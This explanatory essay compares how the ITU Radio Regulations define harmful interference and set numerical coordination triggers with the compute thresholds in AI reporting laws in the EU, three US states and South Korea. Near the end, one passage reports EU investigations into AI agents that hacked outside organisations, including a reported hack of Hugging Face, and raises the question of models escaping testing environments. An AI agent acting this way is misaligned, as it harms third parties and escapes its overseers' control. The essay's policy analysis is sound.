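# What the Radio Regulations' treatment of harmful interference suggests for AI reporting thresholds

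## Radio interference, training compute and reporting duties

The Radio Regulations are the treaty that governs how countries use radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, administers the treaty, and nearly every country is a party. The treaty's basic rule against causing harmful interference binds all stations "whatever their purpose", so governments applying it rarely have to find out why somebody wants to transmit. Much of the treaty also relies on numerical thresholds. If a calculation shows that a planned station could affect another country's stations by more than a set amount, the two governments must talk before it goes on air.

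Lawmakers who want early warning of powerful AI models have a similar drafting problem. Since 2023, several governments have written rules requiring developers to report on models above a certain size. These governments had to decide what to measure, where to set the threshold, and whether the developer's aims matter. Governments have made such decisions about radio since 1906, so the treaty is worth examining.

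The Radio Regulations define harmful interference by its effect on a radio service and set no numerical threshold for it. The treaty uses numbers for other purposes, above all to determine when governments must negotiate.

### How one transmitter spoils another's reception

A transmitter sends out energy at a chosen frequency. The energy spreads as it travels, so in open space doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. If a second transmitter within range uses the same frequency, the antenna picks up both signals together. An ordinary receiver cannot separate them, so a listener hears crackle or a second voice, and a digital link loses data. Moving to another frequency reduces the interference but does not eliminate it, because transmitters leak some power into neighbouring channels and receivers' filters let some of it through.

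A radio receiver picks up noise even when every other transmitter is switched off. Heat keeps the electrons in its circuits moving at random, which produces a faint random signal, and the sky, the ground and nearby electrical machinery add more. The power of the noise from heat is Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the temperature and the width of the frequency band. For a band one megahertz wide at room temperature, that is about 4 × 10^-15 watts, and many wanted signals are hardly stronger by the time they reach the receiver.

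Because radio powers range so widely, engineers compare them on a logarithmic scale. The decibel (dB) expresses the ratio of two powers, P1 and P2, as 10 × log10(P1/P2). A ratio of 10 is 10 dB, a ratio of 100 is 20 dB, and a ratio of 2 is about 3 dB. If P1 is smaller than P2, the value is negative, so a ratio of one-tenth is −10 dB.

Suppose a receiver needs a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB to work, and its wanted signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, a ratio of 20 dB. If a distant transmitter adds interference one-tenth as strong as the noise, the ratio falls to 100/1.1, or 19.6 dB, which is too small a change to notice. With interference as strong as the noise, the ratio is 17 dB and the link still works. With interference ten times as strong as the noise, the ratio drops to 9.6 dB and the link fails. The link begins to fail when the interference is a little over twice as strong as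 the noise.

The 5 dB of slack in this example is a margin. According to the ITU background note *Radio Interference*, designers have reserved part of a link's power budget this way for decades, and the practice has worked well against unintentional interference.

The ratio at the receiver depends on power, frequency, distance and the direction in which the antennas point, not on the operator's motives. A faulty amplifier can degrade it as much as a deliberate jammer can. An engineer can calculate the ratio before anyone builds the new station, and a treaty could hardly require talks in advance if this were impossible.

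### The ITU and national administrations

States write the radio rules at World Radiocommunication Conferences, which the ITU convenes every three to four years. These conferences can revise both the treaty's text and its numbers. Between conferences, study groups of engineers from governments and industry prepare recommendations on how different radio systems can work side by side. The ITU's permanent office for radio, the Radiocommunication Bureau, receives countries' notices of planned stations and their complaints about interference. The Radio Regulations Board, a small elected body above the Bureau, considers the cases the Bureau has failed to settle.

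Transmitters are licensed by each country's administration, the government department responsible for its duties under the treaty, rather than by any of these bodies. An operator who suffers interference complains to the national regulator, and the administrations concerned first try to resolve the problem between themselves. If they fail, one of them can ask the Bureau for help. The Bureau investigates and sends its findings and recommendations to both sides, and if the interference continues, it prepares a report for the Board. As ITU describes the procedure, even the Board's conclusions are sent as an invitation to the administrations to act. The procedure carries no fine. It depends heavily on every government having receivers of its own to protect.

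AI has no comparable international system. Each jurisdiction has written its own law, and companies report to a regulator or to the public, whereas in radio states send the important notices to each other.

### Training compute and why governments chose it

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training runs huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the weights to correct its errors. Each correction takes a great deal of multiplication and addition. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one such step of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. ("FLOP per second" measures a chip's speed instead.) The total number of operations a developer uses in training is the model's training compute, though deciding which operations to count is harder than it sounds.

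A rough calculation shows how large the figures in the laws are. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of a leading AI processor of 2023, would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about 116 days. Real chips run well below their rated speed, so a real training run would take longer or use more chips. Nobody trains a model this large by accident or at home.

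Governments used training compute as a sign of a model's ability because the two had risen together. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. Models that predict text better have also tended to do better at both useful and dangerous tasks, although this trend doesn't show which abilities will arrive, or when.

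Convenience mattered at least as much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, lists the practical advantages of using compute. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and often does so for its own budget, while test results require a finished model and effects on the public appear only after release. Outsiders who run or monitor computing facilities may also be able to check the figure. The report calls compute a proxy, something governments measure because it tends to go with what they care about, and advises against relying on it alone.

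Training compute is less firmly linked to harm than a transmitter's power is to interference. Physics links a transmitter's power to the interference at a given receiver, whereas the link between a training run and a harm is an observed tendency, with many human decisions in between.

### The thresholds in AI law

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as "a simple decision rule". The rule compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a value, such as 10^26 FLOP, and those who exceed the value face more scrutiny. Their examples come from outside AI. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue can be exempt from certain record-keeping duties under labour law, and the Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with $250 billion or more in assets. An official can apply either rule using a financial figure, without judging the owner's intentions. Thresholds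 are somewhat crude, since most risks rise gradually and a threshold divides them at one point.

The first American compute threshold for AI was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the new Illinois law uses the same figure. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a note by the law firm McDermott, traces that figure to the order.

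Three American states now have laws on this pattern, with much of the same wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian statute, and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. A "frontier developer" is whoever trains such a model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the heavier duties. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue tests. That text is the engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signature, but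 Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms both tests for the Act.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower and gave it a different legal effect. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, July 2026 text). The European Commission can also decide, based on other criteria, to put a model below the threshold in that class.

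South Korea's rule has the most conditions. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, a model must have used at least 10^26 operations in training, which is the only numerical condition. It must also apply cutting-edge technology and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights.

| Law | Quantity and number | Developers covered | Main duties | Start |
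|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Frontier developers; large frontier developers | All: publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large: publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | 1 January 2026 |
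| New York RAISE Act | Same two tests as California | Same two groups, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two tests as California | Same two groups | As in New York. Large: also pay for a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
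| South Korea AI Basic Act | Training compute of 10^26 FLOP or more, plus the two conditions on technology and rights | AI service providers | Submit results of risk assessment and mitigation, and details of a risk management system, to the science minister | 22 January 2026, with a grace period |

In the state laws, a critical safety incident includes a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. A safety framework is the developer's published account of how it manages catastrophic risk. The states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

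The laws differ in force more than their dates suggest. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) puts the Californian penalties at up to $1 million per violation, and developers are already subject to them. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's duties begin with the new year. Illinois's governor signed its Act on 6 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the substantive duties do not take effect until 2028. South Korea's ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year in which it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life, so the duty exists in law but is largely untested.

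### The American federal review

The United States government has since taken a different approach with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The same agencies were to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. This threshold is based on tested ability at hacking and related tasks, and its value is secret.

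*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), citing three unnamed people, reported in August that the review would concentrate on the leading products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The White House finalized the framework that month but did not release it, according to CBS News' September report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By 13 October it was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an open question. A developer can work out from a published law whether 10^26 operations will bring a duty, but it can't work out whether a classified benchmark will do so unless an official tells it the result.

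Compute thresholds are the AI reporting thresholds that most resemble the radio treaty's numbers, because they are public and developers can apply them in advance. Some definitions also depend on plans. California and New York cover a person who has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, so the duty can begin before the count is complete. That intention concerns a quantity, and radio administrations also work from plans when they negotiate over unbuilt stations. But governments worry mostly about what people will do with an AI model, or what the model itself will do, and a count of operations measures neither. This leaves open whether a legislature can draw such a line without asking what the developer wants.

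## How the Radio Regulations define harmful interference

The Radio Regulations define four terms for interference, in Nos. 1.166 to 1.169, and use numerical criteria to define only permissible interference. They set no numerical threshold for harmful interference, so they offer legislators no precedent for a numerical definition of harm.

### The four definitions

No. 1.166 defines interference in general as the effect of unwanted energy on reception, such as worse performance, a misread message or the loss of information that the receiver could otherwise have extracted. A strong signal that reaches no receiver is therefore not interference in the legal sense. Engineers usually use the word to mean the strength of the unwanted signal, while regulators mean its impact, according to *Interference Limits Policy* (de Vries, 2013), a white paper by advisers to the Federal Communications Commission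 (FCC), the American radio regulator. This double meaning may be one source of the mistaken belief, because signal strength is easy to state as a number.

No. 1.167 defines permissible interference as observed or predicted interference that meets the quantitative criteria in the Regulations, in ITU recommendations or in special agreements. The definition itself contains no figures. Because it covers predicted interference, engineers can apply the criteria to a planned station.

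No. 1.168 defines accepted interference as interference above the permissible level that two or more administrations have agreed to tolerate, without prejudice to others. If France and Spain agree to tolerate stronger signals along their border, for example, Portugal keeps its usual protection. *The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"* (Tenhula and Frank, 2025) points out that a footnote ties both "permissible" and "accepted" to coordination, the negotiation between governments before a station comes into use.

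No. 1.169 sets two tests for harmful interference. Interference with radionavigation or another safety service is harmful if it "endangers the functioning" of that service. The test for any other service is stricter, since the interference must seriously degrade, obstruct or repeatedly interrupt a service operating in accordance with the Regulations. The treaty gives no decibel value, percentage of time or count of interruptions. ITU notes in its explanation of the term that the cause can be accidental or intentional.

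Interference can exceed the permissible level without being harmful. The radio link in the earlier example began to fail when interference was a little over twice as strong as the noise. If the permissible level for that link were one-tenth of the noise, interference as strong as the noise would be ten times the permissible level, yet the link would still work. The governments concerned would have a reason to talk, but neither could show serious degradation. Similarly, the developer of an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations has reporting duties, although nobody has found that the model does any harm.

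### One unwanted signal and two receivers

Suppose a faulty transmitter near an airport leaks energy on both sides of 108 MHz. FM radio stations broadcast just below that frequency, and aircraft navigation aids operate just above it. ITU's *The protection of safety services from unwanted emissions* (2001) lists 108 to 118 MHz as a safety band. The band's uses include the localizer, a beam that keeps a landing aircraft in line with the runway. For half a second, the leaked signal reaches an approaching aircraft and a kitchen radio at equal strength and drowns out the wanted signal in both.

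A regulator would be unlikely to call one crackle on a kitchen radio serious degradation or obstruction, and it is not a repeated interruption. If the crackle came back every minute for a whole evening, the broadcaster would have a good case that the interference was harmful. But when a pilot loses radio guidance close to the ground, half a second may be enough to endanger the service, even if the aircraft lands safely.

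Whether interference is enough to be harmful depends on the navigation system. The ITU recommendation advises setting the level of harmful interference for safety-of-life systems case by case, through a safety analysis that must show the system keeps its specified integrity under all operating conditions. Safety systems often have to detect weak or distant signals, so interference that a broadcast listener would ignore can be serious for them. Engineers do set numerical limits for particular systems. The same recommendation cites a maximum acceptable level for the satellites that pick up distress beacons, but that figure applies to those satellites and is not part of the treaty's definition.

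Ordinary services also differ in what counts as harm. Tenhula and Frank quote the ITU historian George Codding, who wrote in 1955 that interference with radiotelegraphy was harmful when it completely disrupted communication, and interference with broadcasting was harmful when listeners complained. Codding thought a local broadcaster could suffer harm even if outside signals only distorted musical tones. His account was looser than the legal definition, as Tenhula and Frank observe, but it explains why one signal level would not have suited both services, since a telegraph operator can read Morse code through distortion that would ruin a concert.

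### The victim's legal standing

If the broadcaster had put its station in a band reserved for other services, its listeners would hear the same crackle all evening, but it could not claim protection. Under the Regulations, interference is not harmful if the affected station is breaking the rules. The lawyer David Leive, whom Tenhula and Frank quote, concluded that harmful interference is a legal question as well as a technical one. An accused operator can therefore defend itself by showing that the complainant broke the rules.

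Stations that follow the rules also differ in rank. ITU's *Harmful interference (Terrestrial services)* (2024), a set of training slides, explains that a secondary service must not cause harmful interference to a primary service in the same band and cannot claim protection from it, though it can claim protection from other secondary services. A government may assign a frequency that departs from the treaty's allocation table only if the station causes no harmful interference and claims no protection. Governments secure international recognition for a frequency by having it recorded in the ITU's Master Register with a favourable finding.

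This part of the definition has no equivalent in the American state AI laws. If a developer loses control of a model and the model injures someone, the incident counts regardless of the injured person's legal standing. Radio operators share a resource, so it makes sense to protect only those who follow the rules for sharing it, but most people an AI system might injure are not part of any such arrangement.

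### The 1947 negotiations

Governments regulated interference for four decades without defining it. The 1938 regulations, agreed in Cairo, used the word more than 75 times. The English texts also translated the French phrase *brouillage nuisible* inconsistently, as "serious interference" in 1927 and "interference detrimental" in 1938.

At the 1947 Atlantic City conference, held to rebuild the system after the war, five governments proposed definitions of "harmful interference". The United States argued that stations could not normally have a frequency to themselves, so the conference had to define the point at which interference became harmful. The American and Canadian drafts protected the normal service of "any station". Britain, the Soviet Union and France wanted to protect only stations that operated in accordance with the regulations, and the final text did the same.

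All five drafts treated safety services separately, but only France explained why. It argued that navigation and safety services "cannot suffer delay", so they count as jammed as soon as anything hinders them. Other services would count as jammed only after repeated trouble. France wanted the definition to give countries a legal basis for complaints but also to prevent excessive ones, and the stricter threshold for other services helped prevent them.

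The conference spent little time on the wording. On 25 July a subcommittee failed to settle it and passed it to a new sub-subcommittee, where five delegates met for an hour that evening and adopted a text. They thought the proposals meant almost the same thing, and they discussed at length whether to include electrical induction, as France wanted. The American delegate objected that this would require costly changes to household appliances and car spark plugs, but lost the argument. The group's text became the treaty definition, and the new Regulations used the term 77 times.

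The next revision, in 1959, gave governments a chance to add measurable tests. India proposed adding "or degrades" to the definition, with a footnote that counted a service as degraded if interference worsened its average message speed, error rate or signal-to-interference ratio. West Germany wanted a reference to the ITU's technical recommendations. The working group added "seriously degrades" but left out India's footnote, and decided that the German reference did not belong in the article on definitions. Tenhula and Frank found no record of any discussion of the footnote, so it is unclear whether the delegates objected to measurement itself or only to including it in the definitions.

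### The levels added in 1979

The vague definition became a bigger problem when satellite and ground-based services had to share frequencies. A 1971 conference on space communications complained that it led to "a purely subjective estimation of the nuisance". The ITU board that examined frequency notices at the time was already using ratios of wanted to unwanted signal to predict harm. But it admitted that it had no data on how far below the recommended ratio a signal had to fall, or for what share of the time, before the service was seriously degraded.

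Over the following years, ITU's technical committee reasoned that a receiver exists to extract information, so unwanted energy should be judged by its effect on that information. That reasoning led to the general definition of interference now in No. 1.166. The committee also proposed permissible interference as a separate, numerical category and described accepted interference in a note.

When governments discussed these proposals in Geneva in 1979, they disagreed about how severe interference had to be to count as "harmful". Iraq's delegate thought the contrast with "permissible" was too strong and questioned whether "seriously" and "repeatedly" should stay in the definition. Britain's delegate strongly opposed any change. The French delegate and the chairman of the working group took "harmful" to mean "catastrophic interference", which prevented transmission entirely. That reading is hard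 to reconcile with the text, since a service can be seriously degraded or repeatedly interrupted and still carry messages.

The conference kept the old definition of harmful interference almost unchanged and added the new terms, including "accepted interference", a term Britain called superfluous. The Soviet Union proposed the footnote linking "permissible" and "accepted" to coordination. Governments therefore got their numerical criteria for planning without having to agree on a numerical threshold for harmful interference.

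### Complaints about vagueness

The FCC copied the treaty's definitions nearly word for word, and much of the criticism of them comes from people who deal with the FCC. SpectrumTalk (2008), a blog on radio policy, observed that opposing sides in several major FCC disputes had very different views of what was harmful. TV Technology's *IEEE Group Recommends Clarifying ‘Harmful Interference’* reported that the engineers' association IEEE-USA complained of a "cryptic definition" and "vague past precedents". The FCC conceded in 2009 that the definition gives no quantitative guidance on how much degradation, or how many interruptions, would be harmful.

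*Harmful Interference and Its Role in Spectrum Policy* (Marcus, 2014) explains that regulators use the concept of harmful interference to decide whether existing users can tolerate a proposed new use. A vague definition therefore delays newcomers and costs them money, and Marcus argues that the resulting uncertainty and delay affect the introduction of new technology. For example, the FCC gave a company called LightSquared preliminary authority to run cellular transmitters in a satellite band just below the one used by GPS. In the public dispute that followed, the parties disagreed about how much interference GPS receivers should withstand, which nobody had settled beforehand.

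Even the special test for safety services is unclear. In a 2009 CommLawBlog post, the communications lawyer Mitchell Lazarus asked whether a mere threat of interference "endangers" a service or whether something has to go wrong first. By then a third of American emergency calls came from mobile phones, and the FCC had never ruled on whether such calls should be protected as a safety service.

### Harm claim thresholds

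De Vries and the FCC's other advisers proposed a numerical remedy called a harm claim threshold, a level of unwanted signal that an operator must show was exceeded before it can claim harmful interference.

The regulator first chooses a field strength, which is the strength of a radio signal at a given place, and the frequencies it applies to. These include some frequencies outside the operator's own band, because strong signals there can also disturb a receiver. The regulator also sets the measurement height and the share of places and times at which signals may exceed the level. In an example from *Harm Claim Thresholds* (de Vries, 2022), the field strength must not exceed 50 dB(μV/m) per megahertz at 95% of places, with 90% confidence. A level of 50 dB(μV/m) is 100,000 times the power of a field of one microvolt per metre.

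An operator who suspects a violation can drive around the area taking measurements. Readings taken close together largely repeat one another, so the analyst keeps only some of them. In one test over a 10 km by 10 km square, 260 of 65,669 readings were enough to estimate the field strength to within 1 dB. The analyst then gives more weight to places where more people live and calculates the level that the signal exceeds at only 5% of places. In de Vries's illustration, that level is 56.5 dB(μV/m) per megahertz, and the lower end of the 90% confidence interval is 54.4. Because the lower end is above the threshold of 50, the operator can bring a claim, but the FCC must still decide whether the interference was harmful.

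The main purpose of a harm claim threshold is to make operators responsible for their receivers. Radio rules have traditionally limited transmitters and demanded little of receivers, so an operator with poor equipment could object to a new neighbour whose signals a better receiver would have rejected. Under a harm claim threshold, operators may buy any receiver, but they cannot complain about signals below the threshold.

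With a threshold, people still have to argue about how much interference is too much, but they do so earlier, when the threshold is set. The 2013 white paper suggests that signals might be allowed to exceed a consumer service's limit at 10% of places or times, and a safety service's limit at 1% or less. It calls the choice of percentage "a political judgment". For GPS, it gives an illustrative limit at ground level and suggests a limit 10 dB stricter above 30 metres, to protect aircraft. The proposal therefore keeps the distinction that France drew in 1947, but expresses it in decibels.

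FCC (2022), an inquiry into receiver performance, recorded opposition from some users to applying the idea to aviation safety, other safety-of-life services, amateur radio and commercial mobile services. ARRL (2013), the American amateur radio association, had argued that it would not work for amateurs. De Vries also acknowledges that regulators can check compliance only after a system is running, that an operator who obeys every limit on transmitter power could still face a claim, and that researchers had validated the method in only a few settings, mainly ones resembling mobile phone networks. According to Silicon Flatirons (2022), De Vries replied to critics that most of their fears "apply just as much to conventional Commission rulemaking".

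### The defence of a flexible standard

Lazarus thought the vague definition was better than any precise one. A fixed definition would eventually have to be applied to a technology that its drafters had not imagined. A new service usually affects only part of an existing service for only part of the time, and how much is acceptable depends on the services involved. A break of a tenth of a second would hardly be noticeable on an analogue voice channel, but it could severely disrupt a data system that needs several minutes to resynchronise. Lazarus also wanted the FCC to consider whether the existing user's equipment was too sensitive, and whether anyone could switch off the new devices if they caused trouble.

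This is a strong argument for judging harm case by case, but Lazarus's list of relevant factors includes the public interest in each service, which goes well beyond the effect on reception and which an applicant can't calculate in advance. A device for rescue workers, for example, would get more leeway than a video game. Tenhula and Frank are less worried, and think the definition is workable if the parties present evidence on each of its elements, as lawyers do when they argue about negligence.

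A reporting duty needs more certainty than the Radio Regulations' definition provides, because developers have to know beforehand whether the duty applies to them. The American state AI laws provide that certainty with a compute threshold. They also define catastrophic risk numerically, which the Radio Regulations don't do for harmful interference. Numbers make it easier to say which harms qualify, but a foreseeable risk of 40 deaths falls below the laws' threshold of 50 deaths, and officials still have to judge what was foreseeable.

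The FCC has moved towards measuring harmful interference without redefining it. FCC (2023), a nonbinding policy statement, sets out high-level principles for transmitters and receivers. Under it, the FCC expects anyone who claims harmful interference to supply a reproducible quantitative model. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that the FCC had not identified goals or strategies for putting the principles into practice.

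## Deciding what happens when the threshold is crossed

A legal threshold can trigger talks, forbid something, or establish that harm has occurred. The Radio Regulations use numbers to trigger talks and to cap power, and leave the finding of harm mostly to judgement. Legislators writing a reporting duty for AI should decide which of these purposes the threshold will serve before they choose a number, because the consequences of setting it too low depend on what happens to those who exceed it.

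### Starting a conversation

Many communications satellites stay above a fixed point on the equator and share frequencies with neighbours a few degrees away in the same orbit. A dish on the ground points at its own satellite but also picks up a little energy from those on either side. Before a government brings a new satellite network into use, it has to find out which other networks it might interfere with and coordinate with the governments responsible for them. Appendix 8 of the Radio Regulations contains the calculation for identifying those networks.

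The calculation expresses interference as a temperature. Noise from heat is proportional to temperature, so engineers can describe all the noise in a link by the temperature that would produce it, called the noise temperature and given in kelvins (K, degrees above absolute zero). Interference adds to the noise, so it is equivalent to a rise in temperature. For a signal travelling from a new satellite down to a neighbour's dish, the rise is:

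ΔT = (p × g1 × g2) / (k × L)

Here p is the power the new satellite feeds to its antenna per hertz of bandwidth. The gain g1 is how many times that antenna strengthens the signal towards the dish, and g2 is the dish's gain towards the new satellite. L is the factor by which the signal weakens on the way down, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23. A similar formula covers signals going up to the satellite, and the treaty combines the two. If the total rise exceeds 6% of the neighbour's noise temperature, the governments must coordinate.

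Suppose the neighbour's link has a noise temperature of 200 K, so the 6% threshold is 12 K. The new satellite transmits a millionth of a watt per hertz at 11 GHz through an antenna with a gain of 1,000. The neighbour's dish points a few degrees away and has a gain of 50 towards the new satellite. The signal weakens by a factor of roughly 3 × 10^20 over about 38,000 km. Ignoring the upward path, the link's noise temperature rises by 12.1 K, so the governments have to talk. They would not have to if the new satellite transmitted 1% less power, because the rise would then be just under 12 K.

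At exactly 6%, the interference is 0.06 times as strong as the noise, which is an interference-to-noise ratio of 10 × log10(0.06), or about −12.2 dB. The total noise rises by a factor of 1.06, or about 0.25 dB, so the radio link described earlier would have about 4.75 dB to spare instead of 5 dB. It could tolerate 36 such sources of interference at once but would fail with a 37th. Real satellite links often have less to spare, but a single new source at the 6% trigger would rarely cause trouble that a user could notice.

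The government planning the network sends the network's technical details to the Radiocommunication Bureau, which publishes them and identifies the countries whose networks may be affected. Those countries have four months to comment. Engineers from both sides then replace the cautious assumptions in the first calculation with the real characteristics of their systems. They may find no problem, or the newcomer may agree to lower its power or avoid some frequencies. If they can't agree, the Bureau can in many cases still record the new network's frequencies in the Master Register, on condition that the newcomer immediately stops any harmful interference to the networks whose governments objected.

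Crossing the 6% line accuses nobody. The newcomer has broken no rule, and its satellite may not even exist yet.

A trigger this sensitive can also produce too many talks. In 2000 a conference introduced a simpler first test, the coordination arc, for some heavily used satellite bands. In those bands, a government coordinates with networks that lie within a set number of degrees of its own along the orbit. Later conferences narrowed the arc in several bands. A government whose network lies outside the arc can still ask to join the talks if the calculated figure is above 6%.

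### Forbidding

Articles 21 and 22 of the treaty contain limits. Article 21 caps the power a satellite may deliver to each square metre of the Earth's surface on frequencies it shares with services on the ground. Between 3.4 and 4.2 GHz, for example, a satellite above the equator may deliver at most −152 dB(W/m²), or about 6 × 10^-16 watts per square metre, in any 4 kHz of spectrum if its signal arrives within 5 degrees of the horizon. The cap is ten times higher for signals arriving from more than 25 degrees up, because the dishes used for ground-based links point roughly horizontally and pick up much less from above.

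Article 22 protects geostationary satellites from interference by constellations in other orbits. Engineers derived its limits from how much interference receivers could tolerate. The limits apply to the combined power of all the satellites in a constellation, and they allow stronger signals for small percentages of the time.

A network that would exceed a limit gets an unfavourable finding from the Bureau. An offer to negotiate doesn't change that finding, but consent can in some cases. For example, a country may agree to stronger signals on its own territory than Article 21 allows, though it can't agree on behalf of its neighbours. Appendix 3 sets another limit, on the power of spurious emissions, the stray energy a transmitter produces outside the band it needs.

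Limits also partly protect operators who respect them. A constellation that keeps to the main Article 22 limits counts as having met its duty to protect geostationary satellites. A network that stays below the 6% threshold gets less protection. Its government avoids coordination talks, but the network must still stop any harmful interference it causes.

### Establishing harm

After harmful interference occurs, the affected administration fills in a standard complaint report with the stations' technical characteristics, their hours of operation and the periods of interference. According to ITU, if the case reaches the Bureau, officials first examine the international status of the two frequency assignments and then investigate the cause.

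The result of one test doesn't determine the results of the others. A satellite operator may coordinate with every neighbour, respect every limit and still cause harmful interference when an amplifier fails. Another operator's network may exceed the 6% trigger for its whole working life without a complaint, because the affected neighbour agreed to tolerate the excess.

### Thresholds in AI law

AI compute thresholds mostly resemble the 6% trigger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes them as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Its account of the revoked American order shows that a reporting rule can come close to coordination. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers above certain thresholds report their current and planned training, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)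 and the steps they had taken to meet safety objectives. Officials would have had a chance to ask companies about the plans they reported.

Bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be limits. A developer that crossed one would have to stop, however much it was willing to disclose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions proposals to ban developing or deploying models above a very high compute threshold, with exceptions including work by an international safety consortium and training runs with strong evidence of safety.

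The EU already bans some AI systems without using a numerical threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, prohibits companies from marketing systems intended to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems for which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

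Incident reports are the closest equivalent of a harmful-interference complaint. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) that hacked outside organisations. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Training compute helps determine whether a provider has to report serious incidents at all, but it doesn't show whether a particular incident was serious. Nor does it resolve whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, a question Euronews raises.

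### The European presumption

If a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes, until somebody shows otherwise, that its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This presumption puts the model in the systemic-risk class.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers have to reserve computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate their total compute before the main training run starts. A provider whose estimate is above the threshold sends its notice then. Other providers keep tracking their compute during training and for as long as the model is in use.

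The notice can be short. It must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider estimated it.

With its notice to the European Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to also describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools. To rebut the presumption about the model's capabilities, the arguments must "manifestly" call it into question. Before rejecting them, the Commission sends the provider a draft of its decision and hears the provider's reply.

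If a company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP but uses poor data, and the model scores well below the leading ones, the company could submit those scores to argue that the model is not among the "most advanced". More providers may be able to make this argument in future, because the Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that rises over time. A model barely above 10^25 FLOP could have been among the leaders in 2023 but be far behind now. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the argument is harder to make for models trained with more compute.

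Safeguards don't help a provider rebut the presumption. If a provider argues that existing or planned filters will prevent misuse, the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk and keeps the model in the class. The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

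A radio newcomer that exceeds the 6% threshold can likewise use better data to show that the interference would be tolerable. But crossing that threshold only starts talks, whereas crossing the European one imposes duties before anyone has settled the argument.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a smaller model as one with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's copy of the text, *Annex XIII*, lists the number of parameters (the model's weights), the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, the types of input and output, and the model's abilities and reach. Under the criterion on reach, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission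 adds, in its answers to common questions, that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also use designation against providers that cross the compute threshold without reporting it, and may fine them.

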